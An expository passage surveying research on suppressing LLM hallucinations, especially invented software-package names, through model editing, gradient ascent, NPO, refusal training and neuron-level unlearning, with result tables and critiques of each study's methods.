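Editing makes more sense for a known, recurring error that does serious harm. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study one such case in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. Programmers ask models which software packages to install, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register malicious software under one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it. Checking that the package exists then no longer protects programmers, so it helps if the model never suggests the name.

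Developers can identify invented package names without researching each one, by comparing them with a list of real packages. But ROME is poorly suited to correcting these errors because it needs a clear subject and a single right answer. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B recommended Python packages for working with weather-forecasting tools, it listed real ones, such as cffi and iris, alongside invented ones, such as pyeawr, so no single replacement would correct the list.

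Liu and colleagues therefore developed BOUND, a method that finds which parts of the model most affect how likely it is to produce invented package names rather than real ones, and adds small trainable weights there. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while penalizing other changes to the model's predictions. Some of this training suppresses invented names without supplying replacements, as unlearning does, but the training on real names discourages the model from recommending fewer packages. Several competing methods reduced their errors that way.

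| Task | Fall in the rate of invented packages |
|---|---|
| Recommending packages, on prompts used for editing | 79.9% |
| Recommending packages, on new prompts | 65.4% |
| Recommending installation commands | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 12.8% |

The 65.4% reduction on new prompts shows that the model learned more than a list of forbidden names. When it wrote code, however, the rate of invented packages fell by only about one-eighth.

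## Can unlearning suppress hallucinations without other damage?

Developers need the right answer to edit a fact, but sometimes they know only that the model's answer is wrong. They can then use unlearning, which means training the model further to make chosen outputs less likely. Much of the demand for unlearning comes from people who want private or copyrighted text removed from models, but Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, also tried it on hallucinations. They argue that bad answers are easier to collect than good ones, because users can report them and nobody has to write a correction.

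### Pushing an answer's probability down

In ordinary training, developers adjust a model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. Gradient ascent takes an unwanted answer and moves the weights the opposite way, so that the loss rises:

new weights = old weights + λ × gradient of (−ln P).

One way to unlearn a hallucinated answer is to minimize ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives that answer. But ln P has no lowest value, and cutting P from one in a million to one in a billion lowers it by as much as cutting P from 1 to one in a thousand. Training therefore keeps changing weights that the model also needs for other text, even when the model would almost never give the answer.

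Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to train OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, away from harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, the model no longer gave those answers, but it also replied to ordinary questions with nonsense. When they asked which language all people in Europe speak, it just repeated the word "Answer". To limit the damage, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary questions. They also trained the model to give unrelated replies to the prompts that had produced unwanted answers.

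They reason that, for hallucinations, the model only needs to learn which questions not to answer, not the right answers. But in their experiment, the questions to avoid were deliberately misleading and the ordinary questions were straightforward, so a model could separate them by style, regardless of whether it could answer them correctly. They also score hallucination by comparing each reply with a known wrong answer and the right one, so a meaningless reply can count as not hallucinated.

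*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler loss, known as NPO. It works like direct preference optimization but uses only the worse reply in each pair:

loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β).

Here r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, so it starts at 1 and falls. The loss can't go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this floor. NPO's gradient is also 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent, so the two are equal at the start. With β = 1, NPO's gradient is 18% as large as gradient ascent's when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and 2% as large when it is a hundredth as likely. A smaller β makes this ratio fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

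### What the model says instead

Neither loss specifies what the model should say instead. Suppose a model names July 3 as the retired dentist's birthday 90% of the time, some other date 9.9% of the time, and replies "I don't know" 0.1% of the time. If unlearning removes July 3 and the other replies keep their relative proportions, the model will name another date 99% of the time, and that date will almost always be wrong. Developers could suppress every wrong date only if they knew the right one.

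Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, describe this as a dilemma. Aggressive unlearning damages the model, while milder methods leave it fluent enough to make up an answer. They tested several methods on a model that had learned facts about invented authors. These are replies to a question about where one of these fictitious authors, Evelyn Desmet, was born.

| Method | Reply |
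|---|---|
| None | Brussels, Belgium |
| Gradient ascent, with training on facts to keep | a garbled phrase about a lonely survivor |
| NPO, with training on facts to keep | "everybody." |
| ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a helper model trained on the unwanted facts | London, England |
| Attention shifting, the new method | "Nobody knows." |

Attention shifting trains small added modules that make the model attend less to the words that carry the unwanted fact and more to important words in text it should remember. GPT-4, acting as judge, found hallucinations in none of the replies to the original questions and in 5–7% of replies when Tan and colleagues reworded or distorted the questions. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points on questions about other fictitious authors and fell by 3 on general knowledge. Gradient ascent without any protection lowered these two accuracies by 47 and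 51 points.

"Nobody knows" is still a poor reply because it is a false claim about the world, whereas "I don't know" would have been accurate. Steering a model toward abstention can produce the same kind of error, such as Llama 3.1's output that there was no record of Cleopatra.

### Training a refusal

Many researchers therefore choose the replacement themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, push a model away from bad answers and toward the typical form of acceptable ones. In their example, a model claims that the tennis player Henri Leconte won 11 Grand Slam titles, and the intended replacement is a reply that it doesn't have enough information. The question has an answer, so that reply is right only if the model doesn't know it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws its replacements from a pool of 100 refusals to keep the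 model from fixating on a single phrase.

Training a model to refuse doesn't always make it refuse. *REDaCT* (2026) tested unlearning on models that reason step by step. One existing method trains the model to reply "I don't know", but the model refused only 74%, 13% and 42% of the questions in three sets it was supposed to forget. With some other methods, over 92% of the replies that didn't reveal the forgotten fact contained invented content on two of the sets. With the paper's own method, the model refused every time and invented nothing.

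A test that checks only whether the old answer has disappeared would miss these inventions. *GUARD* (2026) therefore also scores the replacement reply, including whether it is free of hallucination. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that a refusal may hide knowledge the model still has. This matters a great deal for private data, but less for hallucinations as long as the hidden falsehood doesn't come out when a user rewords the question.

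Refusals can also spread to questions the model should answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to reply "No idea" about certain topics and to keep answering questions about related ones. It still refused the related questions 3.4% of the time and repeated fragments of a refusal another 0.8% of the time. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars, Britain's fishing disputes with Iceland. Since the model was trained on these questions, it could wrongly refuse more often on related questions that were not part of the training.

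This kind of unlearning, when used against hallucinations, is similar to R-Tuning, which trains a model to express doubt or abstain on questions it got wrong. The main difference is that unlearning also trains the model not to give the wrong answer. With either method, the model must still identify which new questions it can't answer.

### Replacing invented packages with real ones

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) try to stop models from recommending invented software packages, the same problem Liu and colleagues addressed with editing. In this task, a model can usually give a correct answer instead of refusing. Spracklen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aleksandr Churilov, which reports that newer models have not improved on this problem and that all the models tested invent many of the same names.

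Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, repeats a cycle.

1. The model writes code for each of 20 programming tasks and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while holding the rest of the text steady.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle starts again.

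The loss has one term for each kind of text:

loss = 1.00 × cross-entropy on real names + 1.25 × NPO loss on invented names + 1.00 × cross-entropy on everything else.

Every token belongs to exactly one term, so the terms never push the same token in opposite directions. In an early version with no term for the rest of the text, the model became much worse at coding and sometimes did not stop writing.

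The real names come from the model's own output, so the training strengthens answers the model can already give, much as repeating some training examples does. Given a prompt to recommend a web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards, the model was at first likely to name packages called "wsgi" and "asgi", neither of which was in the registry. During training, the probabilities of those names fell toward zero, while those of two real packages, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose from almost zero to nearly one.

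Unlearning took several passes through each batch of the model's own output. With one pass before it wrote new samples, the model still invented 13.8% of its package names, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes. Rewording the prompts in six ways lowered the rate to 3.9%. Without rewording, the paper reports a rate of 10.7% in one part and 12.7% in another. With ten rewordings, the rate rose to 6.3%.

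### Comparing the methods

Spracklen and colleagues tested two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They compared their method with gradient ascent, NPO and partial model collapse, which repeatedly trains a model on selected samples of its own output until its replies become less varied. The coding average covers four sets of programming problems.

| Method | Invented names (7B) | Coding average (7B) | Invented names (16B) | Coding average (16B) |
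|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| NPO | 14.17% | 66.07 | 17.58% | 76.17 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.65 | 16.66% | 67.82 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

Adaptive Unlearning removed 88% of the invented names in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one, more than any other method. The smaller model's coding average rose slightly, mainly because its score on one set of problems went from 66.5 to 73.2. Its score on another set fell from 65.1 to 62.2.

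The larger model lost 4.2 points of coding ability. It uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the researchers suggest that this scatters the training signal, but they didn't test this. Gradient ascent halved the same model's rate of invented names with almost no loss of coding ability, and it didn't cause the collapse seen in OPT-1.3B. A developer who cared most about coding could reasonably prefer gradient ascent.

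The comparison also wasn't quite even. Adaptive Unlearning's learning rate was five times that of the other three methods on the smaller model, and twice that of gradient ascent and NPO on the larger one. With higher learning rates, the other methods might have removed more invented names, perhaps with more damage.

Removing one term of the loss at a time gives some idea of what each contributes.

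| Version | Invented names (7B) | Coding average (7B) | Invented names (16B) | Coding average (16B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces real names only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| Suppresses invented names only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
| Does both | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

In the smaller model, neither the suppression term nor the term that moves the model toward real names achieved much more than half of the reduction in hallucinations alone. In the larger model, suppression accounted for nearly all of the reduction, but coding performance fell sharply without the real-names term. These versions also used different learning rates, which may explain part of the combination's advantage.

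### Is the effect confined to package names?

Spracklen and colleagues describe the change as concentrated on packages. They cite the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and original models' predictions, which is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. These are the figures for the smaller model.

| Method | Code | Ordinary instructions | Package questions | Packages ÷ code |
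|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 49 |
| NPO | 0.019 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 41 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 60 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 0.080 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 18 |

They concede that their method changes code more than some others do, but argue that methods should be judged by the ratio in the last column. But by that ratio, the effects of all three other methods were more confined.

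The divergence of 0.99 on ordinary instructions is harder to reconcile with a confined effect. It means that the edited model typically gives its own output about 2.7 times the probability that the original model would have given it. The divergence on package questions was less than 1.5 times as large. Some of the change on ordinary instructions may be harmless rewording, but the study has no score for the quality of those replies. In the larger model, the divergence on ordinary instructions was 0.30, about the same as with the other methods.

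The test of generalization is narrow too. ChatGPT wrote the 40 test prompts by rewording each of the 20 training tasks twice, so the test covers new wordings but no new tasks. The researchers chose tasks that made the original model invent many names, and everyday requests would probably produce fewer.

A lower rate of invented names doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations. The registry shows whether a package exists, not whether it suits the task, so a model that recommended the same popular package for everything would score perfectly. If no existing package suits the task, the best reply is to say so. Training that always reinforces real names might discourage that reply, and the study doesn't measure how often models decline to recommend a package.

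It doesn't measure calibration either. Generative calibration probably gets worse, since training concentrates probability on names the model already favors, regardless of how often they appear in the source. Confidence calibration could improve or worsen. The model can justifiably be almost certain that the uvicorn package exists, but maybe not that it is the best choice.

### Why package names are easier than birthdays

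A program can instantly check whether a package name is real without knowing what the model should have written. It can therefore label every name the model writes, including ones nobody anticipated, and supply as many training examples as developers want. These include false examples, which Kalavasis and colleagues proved can eventually let a model cover every truth without errors.

When training makes an invented package name less likely, the model can also fall back on a familiar real one. Several real packages may suit a task, and the popular ones probably appear many times in the training data. No date is a safe guess for a stranger's birthday, so the only safe reply about the dentist is to abstain. Learning that one person wasn't born on July 3 also gives the model no information about anyone else's birthday.

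Spracklen and colleagues suggest that their method could work for bibliographies, programming interfaces and formal mathematics, where outputs can also be checked automatically. They exclude open-ended factual claims. Invented references are a promising case because a catalog can show that a book exists, though not that the book supports the claim a model cites it for.

A developer with a registry could instead check each name as the model produces it. Spracklen and colleagues argue that this slows down every request, requires access to the registry, and may lead the model to invent another name when its first answer fails the check. But training on a registry also has risks. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the check labels it real, and training makes the model recommend the malicious package more often. The process would not reveal this mistake, so developers need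 an audited copy of the registry. Training can also suppress real packages published elsewhere, because the check labels them as invented.

### Tracing falsehoods to neurons

Developers have to check most factual claims against documents instead of a registry. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that retrieves documents about a question and compares them with the model's reply. The method flags a word if the documents don't support it and the model gives it a low average probability when parts of the model are randomly switched off.

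The method finds the neurons behind a flagged word by multiplying each neuron's activity by how strongly a small change in that activity would affect the word's probability. It selects the top-scoring 1% in each MLP layer and trains a dimmer for each, ranging from 0 (no change) to 1 (off). Training minimizes the same ln P as gradient ascent, but the dimmers can only turn down the selected neurons, and a penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original.

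A different checking program from the one that had flagged the words classed 27.1% of the original model's output as unsupported, and 11.8% of the edited model's. When a fifth of the documents were contradictory or out of date, the figure for the edited model was 14.5%. The edited model refused 3.4% of harmless requests, while a model edited using NPO with a similar penalty refused 9.8%. These figures don't show how many right answers the model lost, and an unsupported statement isn't always false.

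The tracing helps only modestly. On a benchmark that averages forgetting and retained ability, the method scored 0.770, while dimming randomly chosen neurons from the same layers scored 0.728. The benchmark tests whether a model forgets chosen facts about fictitious authors, so it doesn't measure hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues restored the selected neurons' original activity, 62.8% of the removed behavior returned, compared with 8.7% for other neurons, so the selected neurons do affect the behavior. But different runs selected quite different sets of neurons, much as Cavus and colleagues found for H-neurons.

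Zhang and colleagues treat confident hallucinations as signs that the model has memorized something wrong. That may be true of a repeated misconception, but the errors in Kalai and Vempala's theorem come from facts missing from the training data. A model that guesses the dentist's birthday has no false memory to erase. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that missing knowledge may require a correction or a search instead of unlearning.

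### Does this count as unlearning?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to calling such methods unlearning. They would reserve the term for removing the influence of a specified part of the training data, leaving a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, training on "I don't know" as refusal, and replacing one answer with another as editing.

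By this definition, most hallucinations can't be unlearned. An invented package name, for example, usually doesn't appear in the training data, so there is nothing to delete.

Successful deletion can even cause hallucinations. Suppose a model did train on the newsletter with the dentist's birthday, and developers then removed every trace of it. The birthday would become part of the missing mass, and a calibrated base model would go back to guessing it. Yoon and colleagues accept this because, in their view, unlearning is meant to guarantee that the deleted data no longer influences the model, not that the model is accurate.

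The two goals conflict in the experiments on fictitious authors. One standard score measures how closely a model resembles one retrained without the forgotten facts. ULD, the method that led the model to falsely give London as Evelyn Desmet's birthplace, scored highest, at 0.89. Attention shifting scored only 0.17, although it produced no hallucinations on the original questions. Tan and colleagues conclude that resemblance to a retrained model is the wrong standard when a false answer could do harm.

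Others would keep "unlearning" as a general term and qualify it, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues find this reasonable if each term has its own guarantee and test.

The distinction matters in practice because suppressed behavior can return. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training, or storing a model's weights less precisely, brought back content the model had supposedly forgotten. Zhang and colleagues tried to reverse their own edits by retraining on up to 50 examples. The model took 820 steps to recover 90% of its original behavior, compared with 290 steps when the edits had been made with NPO. Spracklen and colleagues didn't run such a test, so a developer who updates a model after suppressing its invented package names would need to check whether the names have come back.
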